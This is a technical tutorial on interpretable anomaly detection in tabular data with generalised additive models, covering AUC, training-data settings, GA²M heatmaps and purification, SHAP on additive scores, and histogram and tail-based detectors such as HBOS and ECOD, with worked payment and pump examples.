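# Interpretable anomaly detection with generalised additive models

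## Anomaly detection in tables, and what an additive model is

Anomaly detection means finding the records in a dataset that differ markedly from the rest. Banks use it to look for fraudulent payments, network operators for intrusions, and factories for failing equipment. A detector usually gives each record a number, the anomaly score, but with many modern detectors nobody can tell exactly which properties of the record produced that number. A generalised additive model (GAM) avoids this problem because its output is a sum of functions, one for each property, and a person can plot and check each function. *Data-Efficient and Interpretable Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Chang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) presents DIAD, a detector built around such a sum. DIAD works on unlabelled data and can also use a few labels where an analyst has them.

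### Records, features and scores

A table holds one record per row and one property, or feature, per column. Some features are numerical, such as a temperature, and others are categorical, such as a colour. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists what makes such data awkward: the numerical columns have different ranges, values are often missing or wrong, and the order of the columns is meaningless, unlike the order of pixels in a photograph. A card payment, for example, might have an amount in euros, an hour of the day, a country code and a yes-or-no field for whether the card was present. The distance between two payments across those four columns has no obvious definition.

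*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In its formal definition, normal records come from a probability distribution with density p⁺(x), and a record x is an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small threshold τ. Since p⁺ is usually unknown, a detector has to estimate it from data, or estimate something else that ranks records in the same order.

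Labels would help, but they are scarce because anomalies are rare and confirming one can require an expert such as a pathologist or an aerospace engineer. Anomalies also vary, since anything that is not normal counts, so fifty known frauds may be a poor guide to a new kind of fraud.

A higher score usually means a more unusual record, a convention that *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) also follows. The scale is arbitrary. Negative log-density works as well as negative density, because any strictly increasing transformation preserves the ranking. Only the ranking matters until someone needs a threshold to decide which records to investigate. Where a missed case could do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, it makes sense to set the threshold low and accept more false alarms. A monitoring system that processes millions of events a day needs a higher threshold to keep the number of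 false alarms manageable.

### AUC

Because the ranking is what counts, the standard measure of a detector looks only at the ranking. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal record. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve in question being the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal records wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves. The area and the chance are the same number.) Take five card payments, two of them fraudulent:

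| Payment | In truth | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| A | normal | 0.2 |
| B | normal | 0.5 |
| C | fraud | 0.6 |
| D | normal | 0.7 |
| E | fraud | 0.9 |

Pairing each of the two frauds with each of the three normal payments gives six pairs. Fraud E scores higher than A, B and D, which gives three correct pairs. Fraud C scores higher than A and B but lower than D, which gives two more. The AUC is the share of correct pairs, here 5/6, or about 83%. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Random scores give an AUC of 50% on average, and a detector with an AUC well under 50% tends to score normal records above anomalies.

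A high AUC can make a detector look better than it is when anomalies are very rare. With 10,000 normal records and 10 anomalies, an AUC of 99% means that the average anomaly still has about 100 normal records ranked above it, which an analyst working down the list has to check first. Partly for this reason, researchers often also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged records are real anomalies. Han and colleagues computed both and found similar patterns.

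### Three kinds of training data

Two detectors can have very different AUCs on the same table simply because they were trained on different rows. *ICLAD* (Wei and Armanfard, 2026) distinguishes three settings.

Training data is **clean** when every record is normal, which Wei and Armanfard call the one-class setting. This setting suits a factory that has logged a machine only while engineers were certain it was healthy.

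**Contaminated** training data has no labels, and an unknown share of its records are anomalies. Ruff and colleagues write the distribution of the data as a mixture, P = (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal records, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies and η is the contamination rate. If η is 0.02, a table of 10,000 rows contains about 200 anomalies, and a detector fitted to the whole table will learn from them as if they were normal. The larger η is, the more the anomalies distort the estimate of what is normal.

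In the setting with **a few labelled anomalies**, an analyst has marked a small number of records as anomalous and left the rest unlabelled. The unlabelled records may well include more anomalies.

This last setting is usually called "semi-supervised", but the term is ambiguous. Earlier writers used it for training on clean data, and some papers still do. Ruff and colleagues call this older usage confusing.

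The differences are large enough to change conclusions. In ADBench, a benchmark of 30 detectors on 57 datasets, Han and colleagues repeated the anomalies up to six times in both the training and the test data. At six copies, the median AUC of the detectors that use no labels fell by 16%, while that of the detectors with labels barely changed. They suggest that this is because unlabelled detection relies on anomalies being a small minority, and the copies make them a larger share of the data. Even a few labels help. With 1% of the training anomalies labelled, most of the detectors designed for partial labels outperformed the best detector that uses none, whereas most ordinary classifiers needed 10% to do so.

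Papers that use the same benchmark can train their detectors under different conditions. Han and colleagues trained on 70% of each dataset and kept the proportion of anomalies the same in the training and test parts, so their unlabelled detectors trained on contaminated data. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a detector called OutFormer on the same benchmark with only normal records in the training part. That is an easier problem, and any comparison of the two groups of AUCs should mention the difference.

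### Common kinds of detector

The simplest detectors measure distance. A nearest-neighbour detector scores a record by its distance to the k-th closest training record, so a record with no near neighbours scores high.

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) proposes isolating anomalies directly, without first building a profile of normal records. The algorithm picks a feature at random, cuts its range at a random value, and repeats this on each part until every record is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. An unusual record usually ends up alone after few cuts, so a record with a short average path over many such trees gets a high anomaly score.

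Other methods use neural networks. An autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct its input, typically after squeezing it through a narrow layer, and the reconstruction error is the anomaly score. This works if the network reconstructs normal records well and anomalous ones badly. A one-class network such as DeepSVDD maps normal records into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new record by its distance from the centre, as *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) summarises it. In *Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data with Internal Contrastive Learning*, Shenkar and Wolf hide part of a record and train a network to match it with the visible rest. The score is the contrastive loss, which is large when the match is poor.

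The newest kind is the pretrained in-context detector. Wei and Armanfard trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on 52 million artificial detection tasks covering all three settings. Given the training rows from a new table and a record to check, the network scores the record without any change to its weights. OutFormer works in much the same way, but only with clean training rows.

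An analyst can check a nearest-neighbour score fairly directly by looking at the neighbours. The path of a record through one isolation tree is just as easy to follow, though a forest has many trees. Autoencoders, one-class networks, contrastive detectors and in-context detectors allow no comparable check, because they pass all the features together through layers of non-linear functions. The effect of the amount on the score then depends on the hour, the country and every other feature, so the score cannot be divided exactly into parts that a person could read. An autoencoder's error is a sum over columns, but the error in the "amount" column depends on how the network rebuilt the amount from the whole record, so another column may be the cause of a large error there.

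Researchers usually explain an opaque detector like this with a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a finished model's output by querying the model from outside. LIME, a widely used method, feeds the model many slightly altered copies of a record and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. SHAP, also widely used, credits each feature with the average change in the output when its value is added to different subsets of the other features. Both give approximate answers in practice, and Chang and colleagues point out that researchers designed them for supervised models, so applying them to detection without labels may not be straightforward.

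### The additive model

The GAM comes from statistics. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, started from linear regression, which predicts a quantity y from a constant plus a multiple of each feature, β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …. In that model an extra year of age has the same effect at 30 as at 80. Hastie and Tibshirani replaced each product βⱼxⱼ by a smooth function of xⱼ whose shape the data determine. They estimated the functions one at a time with a scatterplot smoother, for instance one that fits a short straight line around each point, and went round the features repeatedly until the fit settled. In today's usual notation the model is

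g(y) = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here f₀ is a constant and fⱼ is the shape function for feature j. The link function g puts the prediction on a suitable scale. If y is a yes-or-no outcome and p is the probability of a yes, the common choice is log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any real value, as a sum can. Strictly, g applies to the expected value of y, but the literature commonly leaves out the expectation. Hastie and Tibshirani also required each function to average zero over the data. Without a rule like this, adding 5 to one function and subtracting 5 from another would change their graphs but not the model.

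The additive form makes the model readable but also limits it, as *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) notes. Suppose small payments at kiosks and large payments at jewellers are normal, while large payments at kiosks and small payments at jewellers are suspicious. An additive model gives each payment the score f₁(amount) + f₂(shop). The scores of the two suspicious payments add up to f₁(small) + f₁(large) + f₂(kiosk) + f₂(jeweller), and so do the scores of the two normal ones, so no choice of f₁ and f₂ can put both suspicious payments above both normal ones. Han and colleagues call records that break the usual relations between features "dependency anomalies", and a plain GAM is poorly suited to finding them.

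Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, extended the GAM with functions of two features at once:

g(y) = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ﹥ⱼ₎ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Lou and colleagues named the model that adds functions of one and two features the GA²M. The functions of one feature are its main effects, and the functions of two are its pairwise terms. The model stops at pairs because one can still draw a pairwise term as a heatmap. Lou and colleagues use the function log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃ to show what counts as an interaction. The logarithm equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃), so two main effects can express it exactly, even though x₁ and x₃ appear together inside it. Only the product x₂x₃ needs a pairwise term. The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of features (30 features make 435 pairs), so Lou and colleagues rank the candidates and add only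 a few.

All of these formulas have a y on the left, some known outcome to fit. In detection without labels there is no y, and no need for a link function either. The sum is itself the anomaly score:

S(x) = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ﹥ⱼ₎ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

If payment E in the table above was a large payment at a kiosk, its score of 0.9 might consist of a constant 0.1, plus 0.2 for the amount, 0.1 for the shop and 0.5 for the combination of the two. The constant is the same for every record, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The breakdown is exact because the model computed the score by adding these numbers.

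Without y, an additive model needs another criterion for choosing its functions. DIAD uses how well a set of decision trees separates sparsely populated regions of the data from crowded ones.

### Gradient descent and the trouble with hard splits

Gradient descent fits a model by many small corrections. It starts with a loss L, a number that is large when the model does badly on the training data. For each adjustable number w in the model, it computes the derivative ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss rises as w rises, and moves w slightly in the opposite direction: w ← w − ε · ∂L/∂w, where ε is a small step size. It repeats this cycle, often thousands of times. Back-propagation computes all the derivatives in a single backward sweep by applying the chain rule from the loss back through the layers and reusing intermediate results. This makes gradient descent practical for a model with millions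 of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent requires each step of the computation to have a useful derivative.

A decision tree made of hard splits does not meet this condition. For example, a split might send a payment right if its amount exceeds 100 euros and left otherwise. If the threshold moves to 101 and no payment in the data lies between the two values, every payment goes the same way as before and the loss doesn't change. The derivative with respect to the threshold is therefore zero, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to move it. At the isolated thresholds where a payment changes sides, the loss generally jumps, so it has no derivative there. The choice of feature is also discrete, since a tree splits on either the amount or the hour, with no intermediate options. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) identify these two obstacles, feature selection and the step function,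 in *NODE-GAM*, and train their additive trees with soft versions of both. Conventional tree algorithms don't need derivatives because they try many candidate splits and keep the best.

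## How an additive score is read from plots

A trained additive detector can be represented by a constant and a set of graphs. Each main effect is a curve that plots a feature's contribution to the anomaly score against the feature's value. Each pairwise term is a heatmap in which colour shows the pair's contribution. To score a record by hand, a reader finds its values on every graph, reads off the contributions and adds them to the constant.

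### One payment scored by hand

Suppose a card company's detector uses three features (amount, hour and shop) and one pairwise term for amount and shop. The numbers are invented, and the curves are flat steps to keep the arithmetic short.

| Feature | Value | Share of payments | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | under €50 | 50% | −0.20 |
| Amount | €50 to €500 | 40% | 0.00 |
| Amount | over €500 | 10% | +1.00 |
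| Hour | day | 90% | −0.10 |
| Hour | night | 10% | +0.90 |
| Shop | kiosk | 80% | −0.10 |
| Shop | jeweller | 20% | +0.40 |

The heatmap for amount and shop has six cells:

| Amount | Kiosk | Jeweller |
|---|---|---|
| under €50 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| €50 to €500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| over €500 | +0.25 | −1.00 |

The constant is 0.60. A payment of €900 to a kiosk at 3 a.m. scores

0.60 + 1.00 (amount) + 0.90 (hour) − 0.10 (shop) + 0.25 (amount with shop) = 2.65

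The amount contributes most to the high score, followed by the hour and then the combination of a large amount with a kiosk. The shop comes last and lowers the score, because most payments go to kiosks.

The same €900 paid to a jeweller at the same hour would score 0.60 + 1.00 + 0.90 + 0.40 − 1.00 = 1.90. The amount and the shop separately add 1.40, and the heatmap subtracts 1.00 because large payments are less surprising at a jeweller's. A heatmap like this one corrects the two curves and makes little sense without them, so the −1.00 does not mean that large payments to jewellers are the most ordinary payments of all.

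### Local and global reading

The calculation above is a local reading, which explains why one record got its score. An analyst can also read the same graphs globally, by looking along a whole curve to see which values the detector treats as unusual in any record. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) define a global explanation as one where the contribution of a feature or group of features depends only on the values of those features, whereas in a local explanation it may depend on every value in the record. In the example, the hour adds 0.90 to every night-time payment, whatever the amount, so this part of the explanation of one night-time payment also applies to all the others.

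Chang and colleagues give a local reading for DIAD on a dataset of about 11,000 records, each with six features taken from mammograms. For the record with the highest score they show the four largest contributions. Three are main effects, for unusually high contrast, noise and area, and the fourth is a heatmap of area against grey level. The record falls in the middle of both ranges on that heatmap, a combination that is rare in the data. (The paper calls the area "large" on the curve and "middle" on the heatmap, which is a good reason to look at the axes and not only at the captions.)

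The second example uses photographs of celebrities described by 40 yes-or-no attributes. Grey hair, a moustache, a receding hairline and rosy cheeks contribute most to the highest-scoring picture. The lowest-scoring picture lacks grey hair, a receding hairline, rosy cheeks and pale skin, and each absence lowers its score. The curves for the whole dataset mostly reflect who is in it. Most of the celebrities are young or middle-aged, so signs of old age count as anomalous, though they presumably would not in a dataset of pensioners.

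### Centring, and why the account is exact

Each curve in the example averages zero over the payments, as Hastie and Tibshirani required. For the amount, the average is 0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.4 × 0.00 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0. Without this rule, the ranking of the reasons would be arbitrary. Raising the hour curve by 2 and lowering the constant by 2 would leave every score unchanged, but the hour would then contribute 2.90 at night and 1.90 by day, and would rank first among the reasons for almost any payment.

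Centring removes this freedom. For *NODE-GAM*, Chang and colleagues subtract from each curve its average over the dataset and add that average to the constant. A contribution of zero then means that the feature adds its average amount, and +0.90 means that it adds 0.90 more than that.

The score is exactly this sum, so Chang and colleagues can describe the plots in the DIAD paper as "always faithful to the model". A reader can check this by subtraction. Two payments that differ only in the hour, one by day and one by night, must differ in score by 0.90 − (−0.10) = 1.00. Changing the amount also changes the heatmap's contribution, so replacing €900 with €30 at the kiosk lowers the score by 1.20 through the curve and 0.30 through the heatmap, or 1.50 in all. For a model without pairwise terms, the same subtraction recovers every curve from the outputs alone, even if the model is a network of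 trees.

The plots describe exactly what the model computes, but the model may have learned something false or useless about the world. People may also misread the plots, and only user studies can establish whether they read them correctly.

### The drop at 332

A GAM's curve can reveal something about the data that a different choice of algorithm can hide. For example, in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of GAM on MIMIC-II, an intensive care dataset, to predict which patients would die. One feature was the PFratio, which measures how well oxygen passes from the air into a patient's blood.

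The most accurate model was an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a GAM built from many small trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Its curve for the PFratio shows a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. The drop is an artifact of how missing values were filled in. Doctors usually don't measure the PFratio of healthier patients, and the researchers had replaced the missing values with the average of the measured ones, which was 332. This placed a large group of low-risk patients at that exact value.

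A tree can produce a drop like this because a split can put a jump anywhere. A spline, the classic way to fit a GAM, joins smooth cubic pieces and is penalised for bending, so it can't fall and rise again within one unit. The spline in this experiment had no drop at 332, and its curve was distorted from 300 to 600, where it underestimated patients' risk. The drop also appeared without trees, in a fused-lasso GAM, which learns a separate height for each value of a feature and penalises differences between neighbouring heights. Dips in risk at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, which the researchers attribute to human intervention, appeared only in the tree-based GAMs.

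It would have been hard to detect the problem from the accuracy figures. When Chang and colleagues repeated the exercise for *NODE-GAM*, the AUC was 83.5% for the EBM, 83.2% for their network of soft trees and 82.5% for the spline, each with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The network's curve also drops at 332.

Filling gaps with the average leaves a visible mark, but values predicted from the other features are scattered along the axis and mix with real measurements. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) proposes adding a large offset to every filled-in value before training an EBM, so that the measured and filled-in patients occupy different stretches of the axis and each group gets its own curve. With values filled in by a method called MissForest, the two curves differed markedly, which explained spikes that had appeared when the groups were mixed.

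These models predict death, not anomalies, but a detector trained on the same table would have the same problem. When many missing measurements are filled with the same value, that value scores as extremely normal, and so does every record with a missing measurement on that feature. An analyst has a fair chance of noticing this if the detector is additive and its curves can jump.

### Why a heatmap is not unique

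Centring fixes the height of each curve, but pairwise terms can still be ambiguous because part of a heatmap may depend on only one of its two features and could equally belong to that feature's main effect. In the payment example, adding 0.30 to every cell in the kiosk column and subtracting 0.30 from the kiosk's main effect would leave every score unchanged, but the pairwise contribution for a large amount at a kiosk would rise from 0.25 to 0.55.

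The effect can be worse than a change of size. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that the same function can have graphs that contradict each other. Take two yes-or-no features, x₁ for a card issued abroad and x₂ for a payment at night, and a score that is 1 only when both hold:

f(0,0) = f(0,1) = f(1,0) = 0, f(1,1) = 1

One way to draw this function leaves both main effects flat and uses a heatmap with a 1 where both features are present and 0 elsewhere. An analyst would conclude that neither feature matters alone and that the combination raises the score. Another way gives the same four outputs, but each feature has a main effect of 1 when it is present, and the heatmap subtracts 1 whenever at least one of them is present. Now each feature seems to raise the score by itself, and the heatmap only lowers it.

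Purification fixes this by moving everything that single features can express out of the heatmap and into the main effects. A heatmap is purified when every row and every column averages zero, with each cell weighted by how common that combination of values is. Statisticians call the result the functional ANOVA decomposition. It is unique for a given set of weights, provided every combination of values is possible.

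Lengerich and colleagues take the average of each row, subtract it from the row and add it to the main effect for that row's value. They do the same with the columns, and repeat until all the averages are zero. Finally, they centre the main effects. If all four combinations are equally common and the whole function starts in the heatmap, the row for x₁ = 0 averages 0 and the row for x₁ = 1 averages 0.5. The 0.5 moves to the main effect of x₁ = 1, leaving −0.5 and 0.5 in that row. The columns now average −0.25 and 0.25, which move to the main effect of x₂. Centring the main effect of x₁ then moves 0.25 to the constant. For both features, the main effects are then −0.25 for "no" and +0.25 for "yes".

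Now suppose foreign cards and night-time payments tend to occur together, so that the four combinations make up 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the data. One pass is no longer enough, because correcting the columns upsets the rows again. After the first pass the rows are still off by 0.096, and each further pass leaves 36% of the error. The procedure settles on the values on the right of this table:

| x₁, x₂ | Score | Equal weights | Heatmap | Unequal weights | Heatmap |
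|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.4 | +0.1 |

The main effects are still −0.25 and +0.25, but the constant has risen from 0.25 to 0.4 and the heatmap has changed completely. With equal weights, the score of 1 for a foreign card at night is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25, so the combination contributes as much as each feature. With unequal weights, the score is 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1, so the combination contributes less than either feature. The function is the same in both cases, so readers need to know the weights to interpret a purified plot.

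Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right weights are those of the true data distribution, which is seldom known. They compare three estimates of it: equal weights, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. In *NODE-GAM*, Chang and colleagues cut each continuous feature into bins with roughly equal numbers of records and take unweighted averages over the bins, which treats the two features as independent.

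This ambiguity also affects plots of real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained a model of Californian house prices and found that its unpurified heatmap of latitude against longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. They traced this pattern to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and it disappeared after purification. How much purification changes the plots depends on how the model was trained. Ordinary boosted trees with two splits don't favour main effects, so their heatmaps contain a lot of what single features could express. Purification moves less in models trained with the GA²M algorithm, which fits the main effects first, but it still noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen in one such model of intensive-care deaths.

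Readers still need the two main-effect curves to interpret a purified heatmap. In the *NODE-GAM* model of deaths in MIMIC-II, the heatmap of age against bilirubin (a pigment that builds up when the liver fails) lowers the predicted risk for patients over 80 with high bilirubin. Both main effects are high for these patients, and the heatmap corrects a sum that would otherwise be too large. Someone who saw only the heatmap might wrongly conclude that liver trouble protects the very old.

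### What SHAP gives for an additive score

For an additive model, one can work out by hand how the post-hoc method SHAP divides the score among the features. Let v(S) be the average score when the features in a set S keep the record's values and the others vary independently over the values in the data. SHAP fixes the features one at a time, measures how much v changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all orders.

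In a GAM with centred functions, a feature that has not been fixed contributes zero on average, so v(S) is f₀ plus the sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over the features in S. Fixing feature j changes v by fⱼ(xⱼ) regardless of the order in which features are fixed, so its SHAP value is the height of its curve at xⱼ.

A purified pairwise term, with independent weights, averages zero until both of its features are fixed, because its rows and columns average zero. Its full value arrives with whichever of the two features comes later. That is feature j in half of the orders and feature k in the other half, so each gets half the term:

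φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) + ½ Σₖ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

For the €900 payment to a kiosk, the amount gets 1.00 + 0.125 = 1.125, the hour gets 0.90, and the shop gets −0.10 + 0.125 = 0.025. The three add up to 2.05, which is the score minus the constant.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove the general result that each feature in a term of m features receives 1/m of the term's value. They also tested it on a GAM without pairwise terms, using Kernel SHAP, a popular approximate algorithm. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve. For such a GAM, the result holds even when the features are correlated, as long as SHAP varies the free features without regard to the fixed ones. With pairwise terms, correlation makes SHAP divide the function differently from purification.

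SHAP adds nothing to the curves of a plain GAM, and with pairwise terms it hides information by combining a feature's main effect and its share of the interactions into one value. The shop's SHAP value of 0.025 looks like no effect, although the kiosk lowers the score by itself and raises it in combination with the large amount. Hiabu and colleagues give an example where the two effects cancel completely. Their function is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. Separate plots of the main effect and the interaction would show both effects.

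A score with interactions of three or more features can't be read from a small set of graphs. Consider three yes-or-no features, each "yes" half the time, and a score of +1 if an odd number of them are "yes" and −1 otherwise. All the main effects and pairwise terms are zero, and the whole function is one three-way term. A record with a single "yes" scores +1, and SHAP credits each feature with 1/3. An additive model with three curves at heights of plus or minus 1/3 could give the same explanation for that record. Changing one answer would lower the score by 2/3 in the additive model, but by 2 in the three-way model. The SHAP values are arithmetically correct for both models but don't distinguish between them.

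Bordt and von Luxburg reach the same conclusion in general. Nobody can tell simple effects from complicated interactions using SHAP values alone, and a feature can get a value of zero while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign. This is a problem when using SHAP on an autoencoder or a pretrained transformer, where nothing limits the order of the interactions. One could also estimate the interactions, but 10 features have 1,024 possible terms, counting the constant, and high-order terms are hard to estimate. In a test with up to a million samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way interaction, not measure it with any reasonable number of samples.

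Some models with high-order interactions can still be explained. Bordt and von Luxburg found a great deal of interaction in a nearest-neighbour classifier, but an analyst can still check the classifier by looking at the neighbours. It just doesn't have a set of plots that add up to its output.

### How many plots there are

A GA²M with D features can have D curves and D(D − 1)/2 heatmaps, which makes 55 plots for 10 features and 20,100 for 200. At a minute per plot, an analyst would need 55 minutes to read the smaller model and 335 hours to read the larger one.

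In *NODE-GAM*, Chang and colleagues report 67 interactions for a bicycle-rental model with 11 features and 154 for the MIMIC-II model with 17. Those features form only 55 and 136 pairs, so the reported numbers seem to include every term in the model, with the single-feature curves and the constant counted alongside the pairs.

Pairwise terms make even one feature's effect harder to read. The effect of the amount is one curve in a plain GAM, but one curve and D − 1 heatmaps in a GA²M with all pairs, or 200 plots if D = 200. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, count this as a loss of interpretability, since the number of components needed to explain a prediction grows with the square of the number of features rather than linearly.

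An analyst can make a local reading manageable by ranking the contributions and starting with the largest few, as in the four plots for the mammogram. But if a score is the sum of 20,100 contributions, the top four may account for very little of it, so it helps to compute their share before relying on them. A global reading has no such shortcut unless the model leaves out most pairs. Chang and colleagues plan to make DIAD's explanations sparser for data with many features.

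## Simple additive anomaly scores, and additive models trained on labels

An additive detector doesn't need a neural network. The simplest ones count how often each value of a feature occurs and add up one term per feature. If an analyst has labels, or an opaque detector whose outputs can serve as labels, a conventional tree algorithm can learn each feature's curve instead.

### Adding up how rare each value is

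Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, draw a histogram of each feature and scale it so that its tallest bar has height 1. A record x then gets the score

HBOS(x) = Σⱼ log(1/hⱼ(xⱼ))

where hⱼ(xⱼ) is the height of the bar that contains the record's value for feature j. A value in the tallest bar adds nothing, and rarer values add more. This is already a GAM, with the shape function fⱼ(xⱼ) = −log hⱼ(xⱼ). If the features were independent, the density of a record would be the product of the separate densities, and HBOS would rank records by low density, up to the coarseness of the bars.

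The payments in the previous section show the arithmetic. Half of them were under €50 and 10% were over €500, so the bar for large amounts has a scaled height of 0.2. The bar for night-time has a height of 1/9, and the bar for jewellers 1/4. With natural logarithms, a payment of €900 to a kiosk at 3 a.m. scores

log 5 (amount) + log 9 (hour) + log 1 (shop) = 1.6 + 2.2 + 0 = 3.8

The same payment to a jeweller scores 1.6 + 2.2 + 1.4 = 5.2. The detector in the previous section ranked these two payments the other way round, because its heatmap lowered the score of large payments to jewellers. Without a heatmap, HBOS gives the jeweller payment the higher score because a jeweller is a rarer shop than a kiosk.

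Goldstein and Dengel scale the histograms to give every feature equal weight. Like centring, this only shifts each curve by a constant, so it can change which feature appears to contribute most but not how the data points are ranked.

The choice of bins matters more. For 10,000 payments, a common rule of thumb (the square root of the number of records) gives 100 bins. If the largest payment is €100,000, bins of equal width are €1,000 wide, and the first one may hold nearly all the payments. Goldstein and Dengel therefore recommend bins with equal numbers of records for features with long tails. Each bin then holds 100 payments, and its height is its share of the data divided by its width, so wide bins are low. But the €100,000 payment shares a bin with the 99 next-largest ones, and all of them get the same contribution.

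Counting is fast. HBOS with equal-width bins took 38 seconds on a million records with 15 features, while LOF, a popular neighbour-based detector, took almost 24 hours.

### Adding up how extreme each value is

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, avoid bins altogether. For each value they compute Lⱼ, the share of records at or below it, and Rⱼ, the share at or above it. A small share means that the value lies far out in one tail of the distribution. They then form three sums:

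- left: −Σⱼ log Lⱼ(xⱼ)
- right: −Σⱼ log Rⱼ(xⱼ)
- automatic: −Σⱼ log Tⱼ(xⱼ), where Tⱼ is Lⱼ if the feature's distribution is skewed to the left and Rⱼ otherwise

The anomaly score is the largest of the three. Here are two invented payments with two features each. The amounts have a long right tail, and the account ages have a long left tail.

| Payment | Value | At or below | At or above | −log L | −log R |
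|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | €900 | 98% | 2% | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| P | account one month old | 1% | 99% | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| Q | €20 | 30% | 72% | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| Q | account eight years old | 60% | 42% | 0.51 | 0.87 |

For payment P, the left sum is 4.63, the right sum is 3.92, and the automatic sum, which takes the right tail for the amount and the left tail for the age, is 8.52. For payment Q, the three sums are 1.71, 1.20 and 0.84. Each payment's score is the largest of its three sums, so P scores 8.52 and Q scores 1.71.

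Because ECOD takes the maximum, it is not quite an additive model. The €20 contributes 1.20 to the score of payment Q, where the left sum is the largest. If the same €20 came from one of the oldest 1% of accounts, the right sum would be the largest and the amount would contribute only 0.33. A reader can still split any single score exactly into the contributions of its features, after checking which sum it came from, but no single curve gives the amount's contribution for every record.

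COPOD, an earlier detector from the same group (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), derives the same three sums from copulas. A copula is a function that joins the separate distributions of the features into their joint distribution, so it contains all the information about how the features depend on one another. The derivation replaces the share of records that lie below several thresholds at once with the product of the separate shares. This step is valid only for independent features, and it removes the dependence that the copula describes. The final score is again the largest of the left, right and skewness-based sums, and both papers report an average AUC of about 82% on 30 datasets.

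To explain a score, the COPOD paper plots the largest of the three terms for each feature. These values don't always add up to the score. For payment Q, they are 1.20 and 0.87, which add up to 2.07, but the score is 1.71.

Both papers illustrate such a plot with a malignant sample from a breast cancer dataset, whose nine features are grades from 1 to 10. Three reach the 99th percentile: uniformity of cell size, size of the single epithelial cells, and mitoses. The plot correctly highlights mitoses, which grades how much cell division a pathologist sees. But both papers misinterpret this to mean that the cells are more likely to reproduce by mitosis than by meiosis, which only produces eggs and sperm.

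Tail shares also miss unusual values in the middle of a range. Suppose a machine runs at 20°C half the time and at 80°C the other half. A reading of 50°C has half the data on each side, so its contribution is log 2 = 0.69. If temperature is the only feature, that is the lowest possible score. HBOS would give the same reading a high score because it falls in a gap in the histogram.

### The blind spot

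All three methods treat each feature separately, so like any plain GAM they miss rare combinations of common values. For example, a pump might have 1,000 records, with one column for whether it is running and another for whether its valve is open. In 499 records the pump is running with the valve open, and in 499 it is off with the valve closed. In one record it is running with the valve closed, and in one it is off with the valve open.

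Each answer occurs in exactly half of the records, so all the bars in both histograms have height 1 and HBOS gives every record a score of 0. ECOD does worse, ranking the two anomalies last for an AUC of 0%. With "no" coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, a record with two matching answers is in the outer half of the same tail for both answers and scores 2 × 0.69 = 1.39. The anomalies have mismatched answers, so they get only one such term in each sum and score 0.69.

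A pairwise term solves the problem. If its value for each of the four combinations is the negative logarithm of that combination's share of the data, matching records score 0.70 and mismatched records score 6.91.

Counting pairs this way works for yes-or-no features but less well for numerical ones. Two features with 100 bins each make 10,000 cells, so a table of 10,000 records would average one record per cell. Most of the differences between cells would then be noise, so a practical detector has to learn which cells to merge.

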